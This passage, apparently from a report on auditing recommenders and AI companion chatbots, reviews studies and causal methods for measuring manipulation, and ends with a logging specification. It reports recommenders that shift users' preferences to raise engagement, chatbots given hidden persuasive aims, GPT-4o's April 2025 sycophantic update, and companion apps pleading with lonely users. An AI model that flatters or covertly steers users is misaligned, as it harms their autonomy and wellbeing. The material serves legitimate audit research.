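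The record of what users were shown may also be incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated preferences, logged exposure and clicks of 698 users of a news recommender. The logged exposure accounted for only some of the clicks. The stated preferences came from users' current profiles, which had no edit history, so the study could not establish whether a preference came before or after the clicks.

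### Estimating hidden preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate how a recommender changes users' preferences, even before deployment. They use a type of hidden Markov model in which each user's hidden state includes their current preferences and anything else that affects their future behaviour. At each step the recommender shows a list, the user picks an item, and the hidden state changes in a way that depends on the list.

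The model represents a user's preferences and an item as two lists of numbers, u and x. Their product, u·x, measures how much the user values the item. The method assumes that people choose as follows:

chance of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the list) × e^(β × u·x)

The first factor accounts for the menu. In the news example it rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for political items, and the second factor doesn't change. The number β sets how consistently people pick what they value. The rest of the method has three steps:

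1. Train a neural network on logged lists and choices to predict each user's preferences at the next step. Nobody can observe those preferences, so use the formula to turn them into a predicted choice, and compare that with the user's actual choice.
2. Let the new recommender pick a list for a user, and draw a simulated choice from the model.
3. Add the simulated list and choice to the user's history, and repeat.

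The network has to make predictions for histories that only the new recommender would produce. Carroll and colleagues therefore hope for logs from many different recommenders, which a company that has always run one deterministic policy cannot supply.

Preferences also change without any recommender, so the method needs a baseline. The ideal baseline is how a person's preferences would develop if they could see and take in all the available content. Carroll and colleagues approximate this with a recommender that picks at random, and call the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. They then score the items a user chose under the real recommender by the preferences the user would have had under the random one. A low score is a reason to investigate, since it means the user has come to like things they would otherwise have cared little for.

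The random baseline is debatable even for a video platform, because a random feed also influences users. It makes less sense for a companion app. Talking to a companion that replied at random would be strange, and the auditor would learn little from it about users' lives without the app.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, with 10,000 histories of ten steps each. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole history, and a third did the same with a penalty for shifting preferences. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were under three sets of preferences.

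| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender moved users towards preferences that made their choices more predictable, which raised engagement. The items users chose had negative value when judged by their natural preferences. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

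These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which an auditor would not have. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model instead, they estimated the value of the long-term recommender's items at 1.28 under users' initial preferences and 2.05 under their natural ones. Both true values were negative. The estimates still ranked the penalised recommender as better, but an auditor relying on them would have reported that users' natural preferences favoured the long-term recommender's items.

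The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting preferences. The simulation leaves out beliefs about the world, which affect real people's preferences. Encouragingly, a somewhat incorrect choice formula did little damage, and errors in the formula led to worse predictions of users' choices. But an error that doesn't affect the predictions gives no such warning. In the news example without menu records, a fourfold change in preference and a changed menu predict exactly the same clicks. The method is therefore better suited to finding recommenders worth investigating than to proving that one has changed its users.

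### Better understanding or manipulation

When a new recommender gets more clicks, it may understand its users better or it may exploit their weaknesses. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, try to tell these apart by finding out what users like before the recommender has any influence. They show each simulated user every item alone and record the chance of a click. They treat the items with the highest chances as the user's favourites. If the recommender then raises the number of clicks while lowering the share that go to favourites, they call this manipulation.

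One of their examples has three ways to travel. The user's favourite is fast but expensive, the second is slow but cheap, and the third is a decoy, slightly slower and more expensive than the second. The favourite gets 50% of the clicks when it is at the top of the list. Moving the cheap option and its decoy to the top raises the average click rate from 25.6% to 26.4%, but the favourite's share falls to 24%. The formula that Carroll and colleagues assume cannot represent a decoy, because under it the relative chances of a user choosing one item or another never depend on a third.

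The same pattern appeared when models trained on real logs simulated the users. In an experiment with data from an online game company, ranking items by users' initial preferences gave a click rate of 43.8%, with nearly all clicks on favourites. A recommender trained to maximise clicks reached a rate of 55.2%, but only 56.8% of its clicks were on favourites.

Zhu and colleagues simulated every user in their study, so their conclusion that "real users can be manipulated" goes beyond their evidence. No real user would rate a whole catalogue one item at a time before using a service. A falling share of favourites could also mean either that people are clicking on things they will regret or that they have discovered something they like.

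### Twenty years of Amazon ratings

Rystrøm (2023) looked for changes in preference among real customers in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, using public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The study measures *Barrier-to-Exit*, the effort a person must make to show that they have lost interest in a category such as thrillers. For each user and category, Rystrøm combined the ratings into a preference score and calculated its usual range, two standard deviations either side of a moving average. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores within that range that come after a score above it and before a later score below it. Someone who rates thrillers moderately for a long time before dropping them therefore has a high barrier.

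After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the period. This fits the theory that companies make preferences harder to change so that customers become more predictable. But the data don't include Amazon's recommendations. Ratings are also a poor substitute for the purchases and browsing that probably drive those recommendations, and the early years have few observations.

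The measure covers only about 50,000 of some 15 million users, because it requires many ratings and a completed change of preference. It leaves out the easiest changes, where a user goes straight from a high score to a low one, and the hardest, where a user never gets away from a category, so any readers Amazon had trapped completely would be missing from the sample. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun". Its main weakness for an audit is that it has no comparison policy, so a change in who posts ratings could have produced the same trend.

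### Predicting beliefs from transcripts

People often write what they think in conversations, so transcripts may reveal more about their beliefs than clicks do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can estimate from a transcript how much a person's belief has changed. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or investing. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a relevant statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

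The researchers first tried existing methods for detecting manipulation in text. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14. They then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error (points) | Average error (points) |
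|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that transcripts contain some information about belief change. But actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate as the models' predictions. Giving the models each person's background and personality made little consistent difference. Newer models may do better, although part of the error is probably noise in how people use a rating scale.

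Over a million conversations, random errors largely cancel out, but a model's average error remains. Two auditors who analysed the same log, one with GPT-4o and the other with Llama, could report average effects about 4 points apart. This bias would cancel in a comparison of two policies if it were the same for both, but Llama overestimated belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful aim. The models were also given each person's initial beliefs, which most auditors would not have.

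An auditor could instead measure beliefs in a random sample of users and use the model's predictions to make the result more precise, as PPI++ does with hand labels. With a correlation of 0.46, predictions for a very large log would make a survey of 1,000 users about as precise as a survey of 1,270 users alone. The gain is modest, but the survey would correct the model's bias.

Users' replies are also a weak guide to whether a chatbot has influenced them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, and about half received warnings about its tactics during the conversation. People who received no warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 3.3 points for those who did. The researchers classified 1,927 messages from the warned group. In that group, people who more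 often replied without resisting moved further towards the aim, but the correlation was only 0.28. Accusing the chatbot of bias or manipulation was not reliably related to the direction in which someone moved, so an auditor cannot assume that users who object were not influenced.

### Reflection without detectable change

A person may also say that they have changed and then behave as before. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 893 Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed and software had rated as toxic. After users agreed to take part, the researchers randomly assigned them either to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour or to have no conversation, as a control. The first chatbots often came across as condescending. The second set asked broader questions, and the share of conversations in which the user reflected on their behaviour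 rose from 12% to 34%. One participant called the exchange cathartic and promised to be less toxic.

The people who talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group on any measure in the four weeks after moderators removed their comments. The measures included how toxic their later comments were and whether moderators removed more of them. People who had reflective conversations did not improve more than others.

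Foote and colleagues suggest several explanations. Participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, or meant to change but failed. Participants who had been more toxic beforehand were more likely to have hostile conversations, so the reflective ones may have had little to improve. The experiment didn't measure beliefs, which may have changed without affecting behaviour. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about beliefs and behaviour should measure both, as Akbulut and colleagues did.

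### Outcomes outside the log

A companion app's log usually doesn't record how long its users spend with other chatbots, or outcomes such as sleep and time with friends. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that 312 of 408 people who donated their ChatGPT histories also used another chatbot or AI service more than once a month. If such a person spends ten more minutes on the companion app, those minutes might have come from sleep or from a rival app, and the two have different implications for harm.

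Delayed effects are hard to measure even when the log records the outcome. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the changes lasted a week. An auditor could follow users for six months, which would be long enough, but the company may have released several new versions in that time, making it hard to isolate the effect of any one version.

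A survey of current users can make a harmful feature look helpful, because the people it harmed may have left. Suppose 1,000 people use the companion app with pleas and 1,000 similar people use it without them, and both groups later rate their wellbeing out of 10. The pleas upset 300 people, who delete the app. They rate their wellbeing 3, but would have rated it 6 without the pleas. Everyone else gives a rating of 8 in either case. A survey of current users would find an average of 8 with pleas and 7.4 without, although the true average with pleas is 6.5.

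In one of their simulations, Zhu and colleagues count users who have left as making no clicks, which is correct. There is no obvious wellbeing rating to give these users, since someone who deletes a companion app might feel better or worse. If the auditor assumes only that the 300 missing ratings lie between 0 and 10, the average rating with pleas could be from 5.6 to 8.6, so the auditor can't tell whether the pleas did harm.

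Effects can also pass from one user to another. Suppose a chatbot persuades someone that therapy is useless, and that person persuades a friend who uses a neutral version of the same chatbot. Both have changed their minds, so comparing the two versions would show no effect. Effects can also spread through a system that pools what it learns from its users. An auditor could reduce the problem by comparing whole towns or groups of friends, if the company happened to give them different versions, but a log of individual accounts may not show who knows whom.

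### Surveys linked to logs

The most direct way to fill these gaps is to ask people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how a company can link the answers to its records. The researchers offered a short pop-up survey to very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and to a random selection of other ChatGPT users. The 4,076 responses carried the same internal identifiers as the users' conversations. Automated classifiers labelled the conversations for signs such as loneliness or dependence, so the researchers could compare what people reported with how they used the product, without reading the conversations.

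Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, but this does not show whether heavy use caused the dependence or the reverse. People chose whether to answer the survey, and they answered it only once, so it could not measure change. The pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who used ChatGPT solely on a phone never saw it, even though voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

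The same study included a trial that followed 981 people for 28 days and measured their loneliness, social contact, emotional dependence and problematic use. An auditor needs repeated measurements like these, starting before the influence begins. The auditor should also contact people who stop using the product. If the pleas make unhappy users less likely to answer, the survey will miss some of their views, as the log does.

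### Donated chat histories

Researchers without a company's cooperation can ask users to donate their records. EU data protection law gives people the right to a copy of their data, and 300 ChatGPT users obtained and donated theirs for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026). The files included each message, its time and the model that wrote the reply, but no propensities. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected complete chat histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A script on each person's own computer removed names and email addresses before upload.

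Many people drop out before donating their conversations. Of the 303 companion-app users surveyed for *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), 167 agreed to share theirs, but 37 of those supplied only screenshots, which left 130. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely than non-donors to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. An audit of a companion app that relies on donated chats might therefore overestimate how often the app's users are lonely or attached.

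The study of Character.AI users adjusted for this with a *Heckman correction*, which models who donates together with the outcome of interest. The correction is most credible when something, such as a randomly varied payment, affects whether people donate but has no other connection to the outcome. Comparing donors with non-donors on a few traits is a weaker check. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found that the two groups used ChatGPT almost equally often, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But both groups came from established users the researchers had already selected, and the donors differed from the wider survey sample, most clearly by country.

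Donors may also choose which chats to share, and researchers discard some of what they receive. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated companion transcripts and kept 145, after removing conversations that were too short and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts omitted the settings that users or platforms had given each character, so a manipulative reply could have come from the company's instructions or a persona the user wrote.

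Chat histories that users donate are good evidence that a chatbot said something, but weaker evidence of how often it does so. Researchers can also survey the donors, which lets them link beliefs to conversations without the company's permission. But donors who join after months of use can report their earlier beliefs only from memory, and the chatbot may have influenced their memory too.

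## Adding experiments to the logs

Surveys and donated chats can show an auditor how users feel, but not how they would have felt if the system had treated them differently. If an app has pleaded with every lonely user since its launch, someone has to find or create cases in which it did not. The company may already have run such an experiment for its own purposes, so checking for one first can avoid subjecting users to another.

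### The company's archive of tests

Technology companies routinely run *A/B tests*, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests new ChatGPT models this way before release, giving them to a small number of users and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people use the model. Random assignment rules out confounding, so a past test can identify the effect of a change even if the ordinary log lacks propensities. The result covers only the change the company tried and the period of the test, which was seven days for the social chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*.

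The main danger is that the company chooses which tests to hand over. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, note that platforms typically keep their experiments secret and that outsiders cannot reproduce them. Suppose the maker of the invented app compared its deployed policy with neutral goodbyes in twenty tests, each with about 940 goodbyes per group. The true effect is 7 points, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the twenty results would average about 3.3 points, with a margin of error of 3.9, so the company could disclose only that test and truthfully report no significant effect. Pooling all twenty would give an estimate of about 7 points, with a margin of error of about 0.9. The auditor therefore needs a list of every test involving the audited conduct, including abandoned ones.

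Even a complete archive can record the wrong outcomes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and OpenAI released it anyway. It later concluded that the tests "didn't have the right signals" to reveal the problem.

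An auditor can sometimes fix this, because random assignment allows valid comparisons on outcomes that nobody examined at the time as well as those the company tracked. If the transcripts from both groups survive, the auditor can code them for flattery or survey the people in each group about how they have fared since.

### Releases, outages and rollbacks

A *natural experiment* is a change that nobody made for research and that affects only some users, or everyone at a known moment. Suppose a fault on one of the invented app's servers replaces every plea with a neutral goodbye for a day. On that server, the share of users who stay falls from 29% to 20%. On the other servers it falls from 29% to 27%, perhaps because it is a Friday. The difference between the two falls, 7 points, is the effect of the deployed policy. This calculation, called *difference-in-differences*, assumes that both groups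 would have changed by the same amount without the fault. A complete outage is less useful because the app records nothing, so the auditor has to measure outcomes such as sleep another way.

The GPT-4o update is an unusually well-documented case. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the model's hidden instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even small or rare effects might show up in the logs.

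With those records, an auditor could compare users who got the update on Thursday with users still waiting for it, hour by hour. The comparison would be sound if the order of release was unrelated to how people used ChatGPT, but OpenAI does not say how it chose the order. The auditor could then check whether any change reversed after the rollback, since a change that appears and disappears with the update is much less likely to be a coincidence.

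Several things would still complicate the analysis. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, so its effect can't be attributed to flattery alone. The new system prompt made the end of the episode less distinct. News of the problem spread while the model was live, and some people may have opened ChatGPT just to see it flatter them. Most importantly, users had the unaltered version for only two to four days, which is too short for dependence to develop.

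A second switch came that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and then restored GPT-4o for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that many people had become attached to the older model and complained that the new one had forgotten their rapport. An auditor could compare how paying and non-paying users changed after the restoration. But losing a familiar companion can itself lower wellbeing, so a drop after the switch would not show that the old model had been good for users. Such reactions also form quickly. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts around model releases, found that opinion of GPT-5 in roughly the first nine days correlated strongly (0.78) with opinion over the full period studied.

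### Performative power and display slots

Some natural experiments happen every time a page loads. Recommenders usually score each item and put the highest-scoring one in the top slot. Two items with almost the same score therefore get very different positions, and comparing them shows the effect of position.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, connect such comparisons to a measure of how far a company could move its users. Let z(u) be user u's behaviour now, and let z_f(u) be what it would be if the company took action f:

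performative power = max over f of: average over u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))]

The measure depends on which actions, users and behaviours the auditor chooses to consider. It is set by the most powerful action in the set, so the effect of any one action is a lower bound. It uses distances, so movements in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the invented app stopped pleading with lonely users and pleaded with everyone else instead. The share who stay would fall by 16 points among lonely users and rise by 4 points among the others, a net change of −4 points over all users. The average distance would be at least 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.8 points, so the app's performative power over staying is at least that large.

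For recommenders, Hardt and colleagues derive a lower bound on performative power from the *causal effect of position*, which is how much an item's consumption changes when it trades places with the item below. The company could swap the top two items for every user at once by slightly changing the scores. This swap would change what people consume by at least as much as it changes consumption of the item that lost the top slot. If what one user sees doesn't affect another, the average change in that item's consumption over all users is the causal effect of position, so performative power must be at least that large.

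They apply this to an earlier study of search advertising, which found that the first slot brings 0.0048 more clicks per view than the second. The average click rate in the second slot was 0.0233, so the first slot raises clicks by about 21%. This is solid evidence of power over clicks, though the study relied on a discontinuity at near-ties between advertisements, which may not represent all searches.

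A companion app that gives one reply at a time has no slots to compare. Even for a recommender, the bound concerns what the company could do with its ranking, while the steerability that Cheng and colleagues estimate concerns how consumption responds to particular recommendations. Hardt and colleagues say high performative power creates a potential for harm that merits investigation, but that concluding there is harm takes further argument. An auditor could use performative power to decide which of fifty platforms to examine first.

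### Holdouts and minimum probabilities

When past variation is not enough, the company can create more with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who go without some feature for months or years. In the companion app, the holdout would get only neutral goodbyes, with everything else unchanged. Because these users get a neutral reply every time they say goodbye, comparing them with other users shows the long-term effect of the app's usual goodbyes, which cannot be estimated from ordinary logs.

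The necessary size depends on the outcome. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of users with the outcome in the two groups. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold:

users per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Outcome | Holdout | Other users | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying ten more minutes in the invented app | 22% | 29% | 600 |
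| A common outcome with a small effect | 20% | 21% | 25,600 |
| A rare harm | 1.0 per 1,000 | 1.2 per 1,000 | 431,000 |

The last row matters most for safety. Two extra cases per 10,000 users would mean 2,000 more people harmed on a service with ten million users, yet a trial with 100,000 people in each group would probably miss the increase. If the rest of the service is much larger than the holdout, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the holdout, and just under 200,000 people in it are enough to detect the increase, which is 1% of a service with 20 million users. Smaller companies can't run such a test, so an auditor should not take their failure to find a rare harm as evidence of safety.

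Holdouts also have more ordinary problems. Their original members become long-time users, so the company has to assign a share of new users to the holdout as they join. The auditor has to follow everyone originally assigned, including people who leave. If the app's learning algorithm pools data from all users, what it learns by pleading with users outside the holdout can change how it talks to those in it.

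Questions about single replies can be answered with a smaller experiment, which sets a minimum probability for a reply the app would otherwise never give. An app that would otherwise plead with every lonely user to stay could give a neutral goodbye 5% of the time, which restores overlap because similar users would then receive both replies. Out of 4,000 goodbyes from lonely users, about 200 would get a neutral reply, enough to estimate the share of users who stay after a neutral reply to within about 7 percentage points. No inverse-probability weight would exceed 20. Only the neutral reply needs a minimum. If the app already pleads with lonely users, the auditor has no reason to require more pleas, and requiring every possible action to occur sometimes would force the company to try harmful ones.

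### Probes that fill the gaps

A company or auditor can also run a limited number of new interactions, chosen to cover what the log lacks. In October 2026, Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, published a method for choosing these *probes*. Let d(s, a) be how often the target policy would take action a in state s, and let q(s, a) be how often that pair occurs in the log and the probes combined, with both expressed as shares. They choose probes to minimise:

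mismatch = Σ d(s, a)² ÷ q(s, a)

The mismatch is 1 if the data exactly match what the target policy would do. It grows without limit as a pair that the policy would produce becomes rarer in the data. Under certain conditions, the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most proportional to the mismatch divided by the number of interactions.

For single decisions, the effective sample size after weighting is the size of the log divided by the mismatch. Neutral goodbyes to lonely users make up 8% of the invented log, and neutral goodbyes to others make up 48%. The always-neutral policy would raise these shares to 40% and 60%, so its mismatch is 0.4² ÷ 0.08 + 0.6² ÷ 0.48 = 2.75. Dividing 10,000 by 2.75 gives the effective sample size found earlier, 3,636. Adding 1,000 goodbyes under the deployed policy would raise it to 4,000. It would rise to 5,000 if those 1,000 users all got neutral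 replies, and to about 6,100 if they were also all lonely.

In longer interactions, the auditor can't simply choose the states, because a probe has to reach them through its own actions. The method therefore works in rounds, usually three:

1. Use all the data so far to estimate how each action leads from one state to the next.
2. Use those estimates to predict which states the target policy would visit and what it would do there.
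3. Find the reachable pattern of visits that would most reduce the mismatch, and work out a policy that produces it.
4. Run that policy for part of the budget, add the results to the data, and repeat.

After the last round, the auditor applies marginal weights to the log and the probes together. Li and colleagues compared this with using the log alone, with partly or fully random probes, and with running the target policy. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated value for each method.

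| Test | Logged runs | Probes | Log alone | Random probes | Target policy as probe | Designed probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid maze | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Simulated moon landing | 1,000 | 10 | 10.99 | 11.74 | 10.61 | 7.96 |
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Simulated driving | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The designed probes helped most when the budget was small. With 200 probes in the maze, running the target policy worked nearly as well, and in a few settings, including the last row, it worked slightly better. The moon-landing estimate was still poor after ten probes, since the true value was only about 14.

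None of these tests involved persuading people. The driving test used recorded traffic, but the vehicles drove in a simulator. Li and colleagues also assume that the current state summarises the past, which marginal weights require. An auditor can use sock puppets to reach rarely visited conversations, but they can't show how people respond. In experiments with real participants, the third step could be dangerous. If the log contained few deeply attached users, an algorithm filling that gap might choose replies that made people attached. The auditor should therefore restrict these experiments to harmless actions before any optimisation, even if that makes the estimate worse.

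### Experiments without the company's help

Researchers can change what volunteers see without asking the platform. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension for their study *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The extension intercepts a user's feed on X and sends the posts to a server, where a language model scores them for hostility to political opponents and to democratic norms. It then shows the feed in a new order, with a delay of about three seconds when the user first opens it.

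A total of 1,256 people completed the ten-day study in the summer of 2024. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, and each group had its own control. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their controls, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Feelings of anger and sadness moved in the expected directions during the study but did not differ significantly afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

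Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, such as adding news or favouring posts likely to interest both parties. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences.

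These studies identify the effect of a company's ranking compared with a stated alternative, which is what an audit needs. But the extensions worked only in desktop browsers, while most people use social media on phones. The studies also could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and creators adapted. Many participants dropped out. In the longer study, 17,095 people installed the extension, but Stray and colleagues could analyse only 9,386 of them, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups. A browser extension could also delete pleas from an AI companion's web page, but not from its phone app.

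Researchers can also pay people to stop using a product. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes two earlier experiments in which randomly chosen Facebook users were paid to deactivate their accounts. This method requires no technical access, but it measures the effect of the whole product, including its benefits, so it can't isolate one manipulative practice. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that on open networks such as Bluesky, outsiders can build and randomise the feeds themselves. No companion app audited so far allows anything comparable.

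### Meta's 2020 election studies

Researchers who work with the company can run much larger experiments, but they lose some independence. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics run several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

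The experiments changed people's feeds much more than their political attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2% for three months. Among 23,377 users, they found no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more untrustworthy content, but did not become significantly less polarised. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found no detectable effects from removing political advertisements for six weeks.

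Null results like these don't show that a platform has no influence. Three months of a different feed may barely change attitudes formed over decades. The effect Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 standard deviations, is also well within the range that Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the feed experiment's control group in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's normal feed during the experiment, many of them to limit false claims about election fraud. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the normal feed than in the time-ordered one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of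 the emergency changes.

The randomisation was still sound, and the study correctly compared the time-ordered feed with the one Facebook ran that autumn. But the result may not apply to the feed Facebook runs the rest of the time. If the emergency changes had applied throughout the experiment and affected only the normal feed, then without them that feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been about 22% lower than the time-ordered feed's, not 41% lower (0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This calculation is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently and their periods only partly overlapped. A surge in false claims after the election could also mean that the changes had a larger effect than 24%.

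Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could make such changes to influence a study, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so. Registering an experiment in advance doesn't protect against this if the company can alter the control condition without telling anyone. An auditor should require a dated record of every change to either version during the test.

### Consent and suspected manipulation

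An experiment on manipulation may expose people to the harm it is meant to measure. Nyhan and colleagues say they reduced like-minded content, rather than increasing it, to minimise this concern. An auditor of the companion app can likewise remove pleas at random. Users then receive only pleas that the app would have sent anyway, and the comparison still gives the 7-point effect of the deployed policy. Piccardi and colleagues did show some consenting participants additional hostile posts, which made them angrier and sadder for a few days. An auditor would probably find it hard to justify sending lonely users extra pleas when removing pleas answers the same question.

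Consent is necessary but affects the result. When Smith and colleagues warned people about a chatbot's tactics, it lost most of its influence, so telling participants exactly what to look for could have the same effect. Piccardi and colleagues gave people only essential information about the study's purpose. For a companion app, the auditor could tell participants that some replies may differ, without saying which, and explain everything at the end. Withholding these details is defensible if the study only removes suspect conduct, but much less so if it adds any.

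Asking for consent also changes who takes part. When Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users to join one of the 2020 experiments, only 1.3% ended up in the sample. People who join a study of companion apps may be more or less lonely than those who don't. Screening out people in crisis protects them, but it also removes those the app might harm most.

Companies face fewer such obstacles when they change their products. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not proactively announce the April 2025 update, which reached all of ChatGPT's users. Analysing the records of that episode would still raise privacy questions, but it would not expose anyone to anything new, which is a strong reason to use archives and natural experiments before recruiting participants.

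If there is good evidence of serious harm, the company should stop the conduct, and a regulator enforcing the EU's ban does not need to wait for an experiment. If the evidence is uncertain enough to justify an experiment, someone independent of the company should monitor the results as they arrive and be able to end it. The auditor should write the stopping rule beforehand, because an experiment that ends after a week of results that were bad by chance will exaggerate the harm.

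## What a usable log contains and how to check it

An auditor who asks a company only for "the logs" may receive millions of records with no propensities, the probabilities with which the system chose its actions. It is better to give the company a specification of what to record and why. Recommenders and chat systems need different specifications. A recommender chooses from a list, so it can record a probability for every item. A chat system writes free text and rarely calculates the probability of a type of reply, such as a plea.

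### What to record

| Field | Recommender | Chat system | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Every value used for ranking, as it was at that moment | Exact input to the model: hidden instructions, conversation, memory, retrieved documents | Hidden confounding |
| Options considered | Items eligible for the slot | Candidate replies and tools, if the system chose among several | The auditor can't check overlap, and may mistake a changed menu for a changed preference |
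| Action taken | Items shown and their positions | Reply the user saw, and the original if a filter changed it | The propensity belongs to a different action |
| Propensity | Probability of each eligible item | Probability of each token, and of the reply type if a separate component chose it | The weights are guesses |
| Version and settings | Ranking model and business rules | Model weights, numerical precision, sampling settings, random seed | The auditor mixes different policies and can't rerun any of them |
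| Experiment assignment | Test and group, including holdouts | The same | Past randomised comparisons are lost |
| Updates | Time of each update, signals used for training, order of learning | The same, for each component that learns | Wrong margins of error |
| User identifier | Stable pseudonym | The same, across devices and sessions | Thirty goodbyes from one person look like thirty people |
| Outcomes | Clicks, viewing time, purchases, exits | Further messages, time spent, purchases, exits | People who left drop out of the results |

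Every record also needs a timestamp. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends logging many of the chat fields to help investigate accidents, including the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the system's other components, and any reasoning the model wrote before acting. For updates, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) proposes a ledger that also records who authorised each change.

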